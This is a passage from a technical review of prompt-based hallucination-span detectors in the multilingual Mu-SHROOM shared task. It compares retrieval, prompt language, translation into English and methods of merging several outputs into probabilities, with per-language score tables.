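| French | 0.384 | 0.515 |
| Swedish | 0.522 | 0.648 |
| Italian | 0.524 | 0.646 |
| Chinese | 0.272 | 0.383 |
| Finnish | 0.450 | 0.557 |
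| Spanish | 0.381 | 0.450 |
| Arabic | 0.525 | 0.566 |
| Hindi | 0.638 | 0.628 |

Adding context raised the score by 0.097 on average. It barely changed the score in Hindi, and the Arabic gain of 0.04 could also be chance, since there were only 50 answers per language.

Hindi already had the highest score without context, and in Tufa and colleagues' experiment it gained least from the model's own answer. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o-mini could already answer many of the Hindi questions. Vazquez and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of the Hindi items have no equivalent in another language, so they may well have been easier. If so, the result is due more to the choice of questions than to the language.

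### When the search finds the wrong text, or none

In both of these experiments, Perplexity supplied the text. A team from Airbus instead gave its detector passages directly from Wikipedia. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes how the team divided the English edition into 21 million overlapping passages. For each question, a program picked the 25 best matches, ranked them again with a more thorough model and kept only the most relevant, typically four to six. The team first translated questions in other languages into English.

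The table shows how well this search worked and how the passages affected Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. The search score is 1 if the right page always ranks first, and it is lower if the page ranks further down the top five results or is missing from them.

| Language | Search score | IoU without passages | IoU with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
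| German | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| French | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The two languages with the best search scores gained most, which is consistent with the benefit depending on finding the right page, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern. Having the passages is also not enough by itself. The Airbus team tried a simple program that marked every word of an English answer missing from the passages, and it scored 0.36, practically the same as marking everything. Such a program can mark correct answers that paraphrase the source and miss wrong ones that combine the source's words incorrectly.

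Giving the detector more text doesn't always help. When Liu and Chen gave Qwen2.5-14B the full Wikipedia text instead of a summary, its IoU on English data fell from 0.43 to 0.38, though that drop is only about one standard error if they used the 50 validation answers. Too much text might also explain why GPT-4o's IoU rose by no more than 0.023 when NLP_CIMAT gave it full Wikipedia pages.

*HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* searched Google for reference text and preferred results from Wikipedia. If the first query failed, the system extracted keywords and tried again. If that failed too, GPT-4o wrote a short passage to serve as the reference. The paper attributes the use of this fallback to limited online material in Basque and Farsi, and warns that the passage may itself contain hallucinations.

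Searches also fail in languages with plenty of online material. The team gives the example of a French question that asks for the original name of the town of Kaspiisk but misspells "ville" (town) as "vile". The extracted keywords kept the misspelling, and neither query found anything.

If Tufa and colleagues' results carry over, a reference written by a model is much better than none. In Basque and Farsi, their detector scored only 0.02 to 0.03 lower when it used its own answer as the reference than when it used the search-based one.

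At the other extreme, a detector could have exactly the right text. *When Models Lie, We Learn* describes building the PsiloQA dataset this way. GPT-4o received the Wikipedia passage from which it had written the question, together with the correct answer, and was asked to mark every discrepancy. On 100 English answers, its marks reached an IoU of 0.71 against the combined marks of three people who followed the same general instructions. The three people's marks had an average IoU of 0.77 with one another, so GPT-4o came fairly close to human agreement once it had the facts and a shared definition. The result isn't directly comparable with Mu-SHROOM scores, because the answers differ and the combined marks include anything that even one person marked.

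### An answer from a second model

A model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it when writing its own reference. Karkani and colleagues tried to avoid this by having Claude and Llama answer each question and giving each detector the other model's answer. IoU rose in all 14 languages, by 0.041 on average, with the largest gain in French (0.082) and the smallest in German (0.009). The correlation score rose by only about 0.02 on average and fell slightly in English, Finnish and Chinese.

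These figures don't isolate the effect of the added answers, because the same step also added a third list of spans to the vote. The earlier version combined one list from Claude with one from Llama, except in English, where the comparison is with a single model. The final system combined three lists: one from Claude given Llama's answer, one from Llama given Claude's answer, and one from Llama with no added answer. Each span's probability was the share of lists that contained it.

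A third list can change the marked text even if the added answers are useless. With two lists, a span that only one model marked gets a probability of 0.5. If the team kept only spans above 0.5, the organisers' default, a span needed votes from both lists when there were two, and from any two when there were three. In a trial on the English validation set, combining Claude and Llama without added answers gave an IoU of 0.42, lower than either model alone. Requiring both models to agree could explain the drop.

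Karkani and colleagues kept one list without an added answer because the added answer may itself be hallucinated and mislead the detector. If Llama's answer also gives 1932 as the museum's opening year, Claude may leave the wrong year unmarked. The team also noticed that the models sometimes relied on the added answer over their own knowledge and so missed errors. Without an added answer, the models marked a wider range of possible errors, not just factual ones.

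The team's trials on the English validation set separate the added answer from the vote, since each score comes from a single detector.

| Added answer | Claude IoU | Llama IoU | Claude correlation | Llama correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.465 | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.433 |
| The detector's own | 0.478 | 0.491 | 0.587 | 0.522 |
| The other model's | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.525 | 0.582 |

The other model's answer raised IoU by 0.056 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. Each gain is only about one and a half standard errors, but in eight of the nine remaining validation languages, the single detector with the highest IoU also used the other model's answer. The exception was French, where Claude did best with its own answer.

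Giving the detector its own answer to check against added only about 0.01 to IoU, far less than the 0.10 that Tufa and colleagues gained in English. The prompts probably explain the difference. Karkani and colleagues' prompt already asked for reasoning before the list of spans, and that reasoning could include the relevant facts, whereas Tufa and colleagues started from what they call a simple prompt. Newer models that reason before replying may likewise gain little from a separate answering step, although a second model can still supply facts that the first one lacks.

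### Retrieval across all submissions

Vazquez and colleagues looked for the same effect across the whole competition. Teams filled in a form about each submission and reported that 53 per cent used retrieval, meaning that the system looked up text to check the answer against. The organisers adjusted scores for the difficulty of each language, then compared submissions with and without retrieval. If one submission is picked at random from each group, the one with retrieval has the higher IoU about 70 per cent of the time and the higher correlation score about 66 per cent of the time. Both figures would be 50 per cent if there were no difference between the groups.

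Submissions that relied mainly on the organisers' data, which came without references, scored higher on IoU than the others only 38 per cent of the time. The organisers conclude that finding a suitable reference is one of the main challenges of the task.

This analysis shows a correlation across teams that differed in many ways besides retrieval. A team with the time and money to build a search system may also have used a stronger model or spent longer on its prompts. The group without retrieval also includes very different detectors, such as systems that look only for unusual patterns in the answering model's word probabilities. Adding search to a good prompted detector could help much less than the 70 per cent figure suggests.

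The organisers report a p-value below 10<sup>−59</sup> for the difference in IoU. This overstates the evidence because the test treats submissions as independent, although many were variants of the same system. A team that entered 100 versions of one good retrieval system would count 100 times.

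## The language of the prompt and translation into English

Most of the prompts described so far are in English even when the answer is in another language. To check a Finnish answer, for example, a developer has to make four separate choices:

- The instructions can be in English or Finnish.
- The detector can read the question and answer in Finnish, in English translation, or in both.
- If there is a translation, either the detector or a separate program such as Google Translate can write it.
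- If the system searches for reference text, the query can be in Finnish or English.

A result about one of these choices may not hold for the others. Karkani and colleagues tested the first three in Mu-SHROOM's 13 languages other than English. They compared four set-ups, all of which include the original question and answer in the prompt. The simplest gives the instructions in English. The second uses Google Translate to put the instructions into the language of the answer. The other two keep the instructions in English and add an English translation of the question and answer, produced by either the detector or Google Translate. The table gives the IoU for each set-up.

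| Language | English instructions, no translation | Translated instructions | English version by the detector | English version by Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Basque | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Catalan | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Czech | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Farsi | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
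| Finnish | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Hindi | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Swedish | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

### The language of the instructions

Translating the instructions lowered IoU in eight languages, raised it in four and left it unchanged in Finnish. The average loss was 0.027, nearly all of it from Spanish and Arabic, as the gains and losses in the other 11 languages almost cancelled out.

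The Spanish and Arabic losses are more than six standard errors each, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. In Arabic, IoU and the correlation score both fell by 0.15, roughly as they would if three in ten replies had become unreadable. The English prompt requires a fixed phrase before the list of spans, and a machine translation of that instruction may have led to replies that the program couldn't process. In Spanish, IoU fell by 0.18 but correlation by only 0.01, so unreadable replies can't be the explanation. The Spanish detector still ranked the words about as well as before, so it probably marked too much or too little text. Marking too much lowers IoU considerably in Spanish because only about a fifth of the text is hallucinated.

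Liu and Chen came first in Hindi with an English prompt. They used the same prompt for every language, changing only the language's name, and didn't try a translated one.

Newer studies have tested the language of instructions for judges, which are language models that grade a whole text instead of marking spans. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) worked with judges that rate Spanish and Basque answers from 1 to 5. They compared translating all the material, including the scoring rubric, with translating only the task and the answer and keeping the rubric in English. Judges consistently did better with the English rubric at test time. Among judges tested this way, those also trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the correct scores, against 0.56 for those trained on fully translated material. These were small models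 with task-specific training, so the size of the difference may not carry over to prompting alone.

The advantage of English also depends on the model. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open models grade texts in 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written references, which should receive high grades. When the instructions were translated, Gemma 3 gave grades that averaged 0.83 points higher on the five-point scale, but Aya Expanse's grades averaged 0.32 points lower, and those of the two Qwen models averaged 0.20 and 0.10 points lower.

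The translated prompt may have helped Gemma because it differed from the plain English prompt, rather than because of its language. With the plain English prompt, Gemma gave unusually low grades, averaging only 2.29 for correct answers to questions, and every other prompting method brought its grades back into the normal range. Agreement with human graders is a better test. Mehrabi and colleagues measured it on machine translations involving African languages, comparing translated instructions with a version of the English prompt designed for texts in other languages. The translated instructions raised the rank correlation with human grades from 0.41 to 0.46 for Gemma and by about 0.02 for both Qwen models, but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.22 for Aya. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor translations may account for part of Aya's drop.

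*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) tested three models on three benchmarks of ordinary question answering and reports marginally better results when the general instructions are in the same language as the question. English is still the sensible starting point for a prompted detector because one prompt can serve every language and the developer can avoid machine translation errors. But results for judges are mixed, so it is worth testing a translated prompt on the chosen model before ruling it out.

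### Adding an English version of the answer

Google Translate's English version gave the highest IoU in every language except Arabic, where the detector's own translation scored 0.03 higher. On the correlation score, Google's version was ahead in Arabic too, by 0.61 to 0.51.

Google Translate's large lead in the table overstates its advantage. Its column is identical to the scores of the team's final system, in which each model also received the other model's answer and a program merged three lists of spans. Karkani and colleagues don't say whether the other columns include these additions. Without the added answers, the version with Google's translations averaged 0.59, still well above the 0.51 for the detector's own translations.

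One possible reason for the difference is that a detector may correct a false statement while translating it, as models sometimes do when copying text, and then find nothing to mark. A separate translation program has no instruction to check facts and is more likely to keep the error. The team doesn't report how often either translator changed the meaning.

A cleaner comparison adds Google's translations, but not the other model's answers, to the few-shot prompt. The table below sorts the languages by their gain in IoU and shows which ones Karkani and colleagues call high-resource or low-resource.

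| Language | Team's label | Few-shot | Few-shot plus translation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | None | 0.540 | 0.675 | 0.135 |
| Farsi | Low | 0.558 | 0.687 | 0.129 |
| Italian | High | 0.657 | 0.774 | 0.117 |
| Czech | Low | 0.448 | 0.556 | 0.108 |
| Finnish | Low | 0.529 | 0.635 | 0.106 |
| Arabic | None | 0.425 | 0.527 | 0.102 |
| Hindi | None | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.085 |
| Chinese | High | 0.304 | 0.378 | 0.074 |
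| Basque | Low | 0.458 | 0.518 | 0.060 |
| Swedish | Low | 0.537 | 0.585 | 0.048 |
| French | None | 0.499 | 0.535 | 0.036 |
| German | High | 0.564 | 0.578 | 0.014 |
| Spanish | High | 0.454 | 0.468 | 0.014 |

IoU rose in all 13 languages in the translated condition, by 0.079 on average. However, that condition also merges the spans of Claude and Llama, while each few-shot score comes from a single model.

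Trials on the English validation set suggest how much merging helps without translation. Merging Claude's list with Llama's gave a correlation score about 0.05 higher than Claude's alone and 0.14 higher than Llama's alone. In Catalan, Czech, Farsi and German, the correlation score rose by 0.14 to 0.15 in the translated condition, about as much as merging added to Llama's score in English, so merging alone could explain those gains.

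Merging the two models' lists is a less likely explanation for the gains in IoU, because the same merger lowered IoU in English. Karkani and colleagues merged 15 pairs of lists in English, and only two of the merged lists scored higher than the better list in their pair, by about 0.02 at most. Unless the two models complement each other much better in other languages, translation probably accounts for most of the IoU gain. Merging the two models' lists without translation in all 13 languages would show whether it does.

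### Does translation help low-resource languages most?

Karkani and colleagues conclude that translation is crucial for low-resource languages, while examples and a second model's answer matter more for high-resource ones. The average gains from translation somewhat support this, at 0.090 for the five languages they call low-resource and 0.055 for the four they call high-resource. Farsi gained nine times as much as German or Spanish.

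Italian and Basque don't fit this account. The team calls Italian high-resource, yet it had the third-largest gain, and it gained 0.11 when the detector wrote its own translation. Without Italian, the high-resource average would be only 0.034, so the size of the difference depends heavily on one language. Basque has the least text available of the 13 languages by most measures, so it should have gained the most, but it came ninth, behind Chinese.

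*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that in low-resource languages, models lose more accuracy when answering questions than when detecting hallucinations. If detection loses fairly little accuracy in those languages, translating into English has less room to improve it. However, the study examined yes-or-no verdicts, and it attributes their stable accuracy to how simple the decision is. Marking spans also requires a model to find and reproduce words in the original language, so accuracy may fall more on this task.

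The evidence supports adding an English translation as an easy way to improve a detector that has no other reference. Having plenty of training text in a language is not, on this evidence, enough reason to skip the translation.

### Carrying a span back to the original

A translation creates a new problem, because the detector may find the error in English while the score depends on characters in the original. Karkani and colleagues leave the conversion to the model. Their prompt sets out the following steps:

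1. Read the English translation.
2. Narrow each hallucination down as far as possible, even to a single word.
3. Explain the errors in English.
4. List the corresponding words from the original answer, exactly as they appear there.

A program then searches for those words, as with any other quotation. No separate tool matches the English words to the original ones.

Suppose the Finnish answer is "Museo on Helsingissä" ("The museum is in Helsinki"), but the museum is in Turku. The error is "Helsinki" in the English version and "Helsingissä" in the Finnish, where the ending means "in" and the "k" in the stem has changed to "g". If the model returns "Helsinki", the search finds nothing and the detector scores 0. Fuzzy matching at a threshold of 0.9 wouldn't help, because the two forms have a similarity of only 0.64.

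Translation can also hide evidence that is present in the original text. A translator may turn a misspelled Basque word into a correctly spelled English one, so a detector that reads only the English can't see the misspelling. Karkani and colleagues recommend giving the detector everything in English, but their experiments always included the original too, so the results don't show whether an English version can replace it.

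Results from other tasks suggest that replacing the original text with an English translation would be risky. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) divided prompts into instructions, text, examples and output, and tested up to 24 combinations of English and the original language across four tasks and 35 languages in total. For GPT-3.5, keeping the text in its original language correlated with better scores in question answering (0.33) and finding names (0.32), where the model has to pick out words from a text. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) in summarisation and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

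Marking hallucinated spans resembles the first two tasks, since a correct reply consists of words from the answer. Replacing the text with an English translation also meant translating GPT-3.5's replies back before scoring them, and a correct reply can lose points if its wording changes in translation. The language of the instructions mattered much less, with English only slightly better.

Mondshine and colleagues also found that worked examples in the original language helped more than English ones in the two word-finding tasks, especially in low-resource languages. AILS-NTUA used English examples, so examples in the language of the answer might have raised its scores further. The wider evidence is mixed, however, and *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) cites earlier work in which translating only the examples gave the best results for low-resource languages.

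In one method from the newer judging experiments by Mehrabi and colleagues, the judge translates a text into English and then grades the translation instead of the original. Averaged over the four models, this method's correlation with human grades on the African-language data was 0.27, compared with 0.37 for grading the original with English instructions. The texts being graded were already translations, so translating them again could hide the faults that the judge was supposed to notice. The loss would probably be smaller for factual errors such as a wrong year.

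Even a faithful translation can change a model's decision. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that judges changed 10 to 14 per cent of their verdicts when the language changed, despite prompt instructions not to favour any language. Showing the detector both versions lets it check an apparent error against the original wording, but doesn't remove its sensitivity to language.

### The language of the search query

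Huang and colleagues expected language models to work better in English, so they translated each question into English before searching for reference text. The detector still marked words in the original answer. On the test set, translating the question lowered GPT-4o-mini's mean IoU from 0.58 to 0.56 and its mean correlation score from 0.54 to 0.53.

| Language | IoU, original query | IoU, translated query |
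|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| French | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Italian | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Swedish | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Basque | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Catalan | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Czech | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| German | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Finnish | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Without Farsi, the average loss is 0.009. The English score differed by 0.01 between the two runs even though nothing was translated, so repeating the experiment can shift a score by that much.

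On the validation set, which doesn't include Farsi, GPT-4o-mini's average IoU in the nine non-English languages hardly changed with a translated query. DeepSeek-R1's IoU fell in all nine, by 0.031 on average, a little over two standard errors. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to do somewhat worse with a translated query, but the evidence of a general disadvantage is weak.

Searching in the original language may help with questions about local subjects that English sources cover poorly. Some questions may be of this kind, because Vazquez and colleagues selected different Wikipedia pages for different languages. However, Hindi has many questions with no equivalent in another language, and GPT-4o-mini lost only 0.01 there. The spelling of names might also matter, since Farsi writing omits most short vowels, which makes unfamiliar names hard to convert into English. But Arabic writing omits them too,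 and the score rose by 0.02 there. The Farsi loss is nearly three standard errors, and neither explanation convincingly accounts for it.

Searching in English can still work well. In *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split each answer into facts and translate them into English in the same step. A program then searched English Wikipedia for each fact and selected the most relevant sentences. GPT-4o read these with the original question and answer, and estimated a probability for each token of the original answer, so no span had to be mapped back from English. The full system, which also included a trained model, came second in French and seventh in Basque, but 11th in Farsi. Anschütz and colleagues didn't compare searching in English with searching in the original language.

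The contrast between the two Mu-SHROOM experiments is clearest in Farsi. Adding an English version of the question and answer raised AILS-NTUA's IoU by 0.129, while translating the search query lowered UCSC's by 0.08. These results need not conflict, because the translations served different purposes. AILS-NTUA's detector had no search results, so it relied on facts learned in training, which it may recall more easily in English. Even if the translation was poor, the prompt still contained the original text. UCSC's detector could get its facts from the search results, so it relied less on recall. Translating the query changed those results, and a badly translated name could bring up the wrong page, with nothing else in the prompt to supply the missing facts.

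A developer can therefore search with the original question and still give the detector an English translation of the answer. Neither team tested this combination, and if the prompt already contains a good reference, translation might help much less than it did for AILS-NTUA.

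## Combining several answers into probabilities

A detector that returns one list of spans gives every character a probability of either 0 or 1. This limits its correlation score because the annotators' votes have more levels. Vazquez and colleagues let teams submit spans, probabilities or both. If a team sent only spans, the organisers assigned 1 to the characters inside them and 0 to the rest. If it sent only probabilities, they marked every character with a probability above 0.5 as hallucinated.

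The official ranking used IoU, with correlation only as a tie-breaker, so teams had little incentive to produce good probabilities. About 37 per cent of submissions relied on prompting. They did as well as the others on IoU but slightly worse on correlation. On that measure, a randomly chosen prompt-based submission would beat a randomly chosen submission of another kind 46 per cent of the time.

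### Three lists become probabilities

Most teams that wanted graded output collected several lists and counted votes. Suppose the answer is "It opened in May 1932 in Lyon." One annotator marks "1932", another marks "May 1932", and a third marks "1932" and "Lyon". The gold span is therefore "1932".

Suppose a detector runs three times on the same text, each time listing the spans it judges to be hallucinated. The first list contains "1932", the second "May 1932", and the third "May 1932" and "Lyon". Each character's probability is the fraction of lists that include it, so "1932" gets 3/3, "May" and the space after it get 2/3, "Lyon" gets 1/3, and everything else gets 0. With a cutoff of 0.5, the final marked span is "May 1932".

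| Output | Marked text | IoU | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A alone | "1932" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| List B alone | "May 1932" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| List C alone | "May 1932", "Lyon" | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Combined, cutoff 0.5 | "May 1932" | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Combined, cutoff 0.7 | "1932" | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Combined, every probability multiplied by 0.4, cutoff 0.5 | Nothing | 0 | 0.99 |
| "1932" marked, but the same probability everywhere | "1932" | 1.00 | 0 |

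The combination has a higher correlation score than any of the three lists, but its IoU is lower than list A's because two of the lists included the month. Moving the cutoff changes the IoU but not the correlation score.

### Two entries with very different scores

The last two rows of the table resemble two real entries. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes the system that came first in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53 but had a correlation score of 0.01. The team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for one list per answer, which gave only 0s and 1s. That doesn't explain such a low correlation, because a good list of 0s and 1s scores far higher, as list A does in the example.

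In the official results for Spanish, English and German, the team's correlation scores match those of the mark-all baseline to four decimal places, so the probabilities in these entries were almost certainly constant within each answer. The team may have submitted good spans with an empty list of probabilities. Vazquez and colleagues take the gap between the span and correlation scores to mean that the system makes good yes-or-no decisions but ranks characters poorly. A problem with the submitted file seems more likely, since other entries from the same team reached correlation scores of 0.38 in Spanish and 0.53 in English.

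Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, where they fine-tuned a small model on 400 synthetic English answers. Their detector had a respectable correlation score of 0.42 but an IoU of only 0.03. The baseline that marks nothing has the same IoU, so their entry probably contained no marks or almost none. They attribute the low IoU to the difficulty of finding exact boundaries, but slightly misplaced spans would still overlap with many gold spans. If the probabilities stayed below 0.5, a lower cutoff could have raised the IoU considerably. The ATLANTIS team lowered the cutoff for one of its trained detectors because that detector's probabilities were generally too low.

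### Asking the model for its confidence

Asking for a probability with each span gives graded output without extra calls. Huang and colleagues did this in their extraction prompt, but they write that such scores are always too high because models are overconfident about their own output. They add that the annotations measure the share of people who marked a span, not a model's confidence.

Overconfidence alone doesn't lower the correlation score, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. But if the model gives both "1932" and "May" a probability of 0.99, its output is no more informative than a list of spans without probabilities. High values also make the 0.5 cutoff useless, since every reported span passes it.

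The team's English results suggest that these confidences added little. On the test set, correlation was 0.04 lower than IoU for both the extraction prompt, which asked for confidences, and the correction prompt, which didn't. However, the two prompts ran on different models.

Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried to anchor the numbers by defining ranges in the prompt: more than 0.7 for a severe factual error, 0.5 to 0.7 for unverifiable or speculative content, and 0.3 to 0.5 for minor inconsistencies. This encourages the model to use the whole scale, but the scale measures how serious an error is. Every annotator may still mark a trivial error, such as a wrong digit in a minor date.

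### Repeating the same prompt

Hong and colleagues, at the universities of Newcastle and Reading, didn't rely on one set of confidences. In their main method, a GPT model labels each answer five times with the same prompt and retrieved text. A program then turns the five replies into probabilities:

1. It collects the marked intervals from all five replies.
2. It merges intervals that overlap or touch.
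3. For each merged interval, it calculates what fraction each reply covered.
4. It averages the five fractions.

If the prompt also asked for probabilities, the program weights them by the overlap and applies an exponent of 1.2, which is meant to favour intervals that the replies mark often. The program then marks text with a final probability above 0.5. The team reports no scores without the exponent, so its effect is unknown.

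Merging can give the edges of an error the same probability as its core. In the Lyon example, the program merges the overlapping spans "1932" and "May 1932" into one interval of eight characters. The three lists cover 4/8, 8/8 and 8/8 of it, an average of 0.83, so "May" gets the same probability as "1932" and even a cutoff of 0.7 would keep the month. Counting votes for each character preserves the difference between core and edges.

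The results suggest that labelling an answer several times improves correlation. Hong and colleagues also entered a method in which Claude 3.5 Haiku labels each answer once and reports probabilities. In French, it scored 0.41 on IoU and 0.42 on correlation, while five labellings by GPT-4o with Wikipedia text scored 0.36 and 0.48. In Swedish, the single labelling scored 0.55 and 0.46, and the five labellings scored 0.52 and 0.52. The five labellings scored lower on IoU and higher on correlation in both languages, but the two methods also differed in model and retrieved text.

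Repeated sampling only works if the replies can differ. At temperature 0, which the ATLANTIS team used, a model picks its most probable token at every step, so five calls would return nearly the same list. Even at higher temperatures, the replies share any errors the model has learned.

### Varying the role

To get more variety from a single model, Liu and Chen prompted it 12 times for each answer, each time in a different role, such as an expert in a relevant field. They asked another model to propose the most diverse roles possible. The probability for each token was the share of the 12 runs that marked it.

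The team found that its system ranked better on correlation than on IoU. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the team's rank in each language) was 0.34 for correlation and 0.26 for IoU. In the organisers' tables, the team never placed below eighth on correlation in any language, but on IoU it placed 13th in Finnish, 15th in French and Swedish, and 18th in Chinese.

Liu and Chen credit their ranking to their imitation of a panel of annotators. That is plausible, but rankings also depend on the competition. A team that takes care with its probabilities can easily outrank teams that submitted only spans. Twelve runs with an identical prompt might have done as well, but Liu and Chen didn't test this and leave the effect of different roles to future work.

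### Varying the prompt and the model

Mitrović, Cornelius and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). They used six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, each with three few-shot prompts, which gave 18 lists of marked spans per answer in each of the ten languages with validation data. The models marked errors with tags, and a program discarded any marked span that didn't exactly match the original text.

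- The first prompt describes the task briefly and gives two examples.
- The second repeats much of the annotators' guidelines, asks for step-by-step reasoning and gives one example.
- The third is the brief prompt with an added instruction to mark anything that has "the slightest chance of being incorrect".

A program combined the lists by cutting the answer wherever a span started or ended, then giving each piece a probability equal to the share of lists that marked it. This is the character-by-character vote from the Lyon example. The team also tried leaving out the three or six runs with the lowest correlation scores on the English validation set, while keeping at least one run from every model.

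The third prompt had the highest IoU averaged over models and languages, though Mu-SHROOM's answers contain many errors, which favours a detector that marks errors this readily. The second prompt was closest to what the annotators had read, but it produced four of the six weakest runs in English. With GPT-4o, however, it gave the team's best IoU in English and Arabic. The reasoning and the smaller number of examples may also have affected the results, so the results don't show that the annotators' guidelines make a poor prompt.

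A merged list had the highest correlation in all ten languages, and the version without the six weakest runs was best in eight of them. A single run had the highest IoU in seven languages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to merging, because the team picked the winners on the test set, and there were more chances for one of the 18 single runs to score well by luck than for one of the three merged versions. This makes merging's better results on correlation more convincing.

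The official results show how far IoU and correlation can diverge among one team's entries. For each language, the table compares the team's entry with the highest IoU to its entry with the highest correlation, which was always a merged one.

| Language | Best-IoU entry: IoU | Best-IoU entry: correlation | Merged entry: IoU | Merged entry: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.503 | 0.463 | 0.477 | 0.649 |
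| French | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.442 | 0.591 |
| German | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.291 | 0.616 |
| Italian | 0.727 | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.739 |

The merged English entry had the highest correlation score of any team, but the German entry's IoU fell below the mark-all baseline of 0.345. Mitrović and colleagues don't explain the drop. Since the probabilities ranked the characters well, the problem was probably how the team turned those probabilities into marks, and a cutoff tuned on the 50 German validation answers might have prevented much of the drop. In Italian, where annotators agreed most, merging made little difference to either score.

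The team repeated the experiment with about a dozen small open models. These models had a much lower IoU, but merging their answers again gave the best correlation score in every language.

### Letting other models vote on proposed spans

Hikal and colleagues used one model to propose spans and three others to each estimate the probability that a proposed span was a hallucination. A program averaged the three probabilities and kept spans with an average of 0.7 or above. On the validation set, a cutoff of 0.5 let through too many doubtful spans, and 0.8 removed subtle errors that the annotators had marked.

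Each of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Max, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 was used as the proposer in turn. The table gives averages over the 11 languages for which the team reports results.

| Proposing model | Mean IoU | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.622 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.609 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.553 | 0.532 |

The choice of proposer matters because the voters can reject a span but can't add one. If the proposer misses "Lyon", it stays unmarked. The voters also judge each span as a whole, so if the proposer returns "May 1932", the month gets the same probability as the year. This may be why average correlation is lower than average IoU with all four proposers, even though three models vote.

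The paper describes a final vote across all four rotations, but its official entries match single rotations that use the best proposer for each language. It gives no scores for the proposer's list before the vote, so it can't show how much the voters contributed.

### Merging whole systems

Huang and colleagues merged five complete systems, treating each as one annotator. They chose systems that did well individually but differed in model, use of search results or prompt optimisation. The table gives the English test scores from the paper's appendix.

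| System | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, quotation | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| o1, correction | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, prompt optimised for IoU and correlation | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, prompt optimised for MaxIoU | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning and edit distance | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| All five combined | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The correlation gain of 0.10 over the best member is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The IoU gain of 0.01 is not meaningful, and the paper's main results table lists the English combination's IoU as 0.58 instead, which would be a small loss.

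That table also covers the other languages. The figures below compare the combination with the highest score any single system reached in each language. The best system for IoU is not always the best for correlation.

| Language | Best single IoU | Combined IoU | Best single correlation | Combined correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
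| Basque | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Swedish | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Catalan | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Czech | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Hindi | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
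| Farsi | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The combination raised correlation in ten languages and lowered it only in Farsi. IoU fell in ten languages and rose in three. Huang and colleagues put the average change at about 5 per cent in each direction, but the losses in this table average about 3 per cent.

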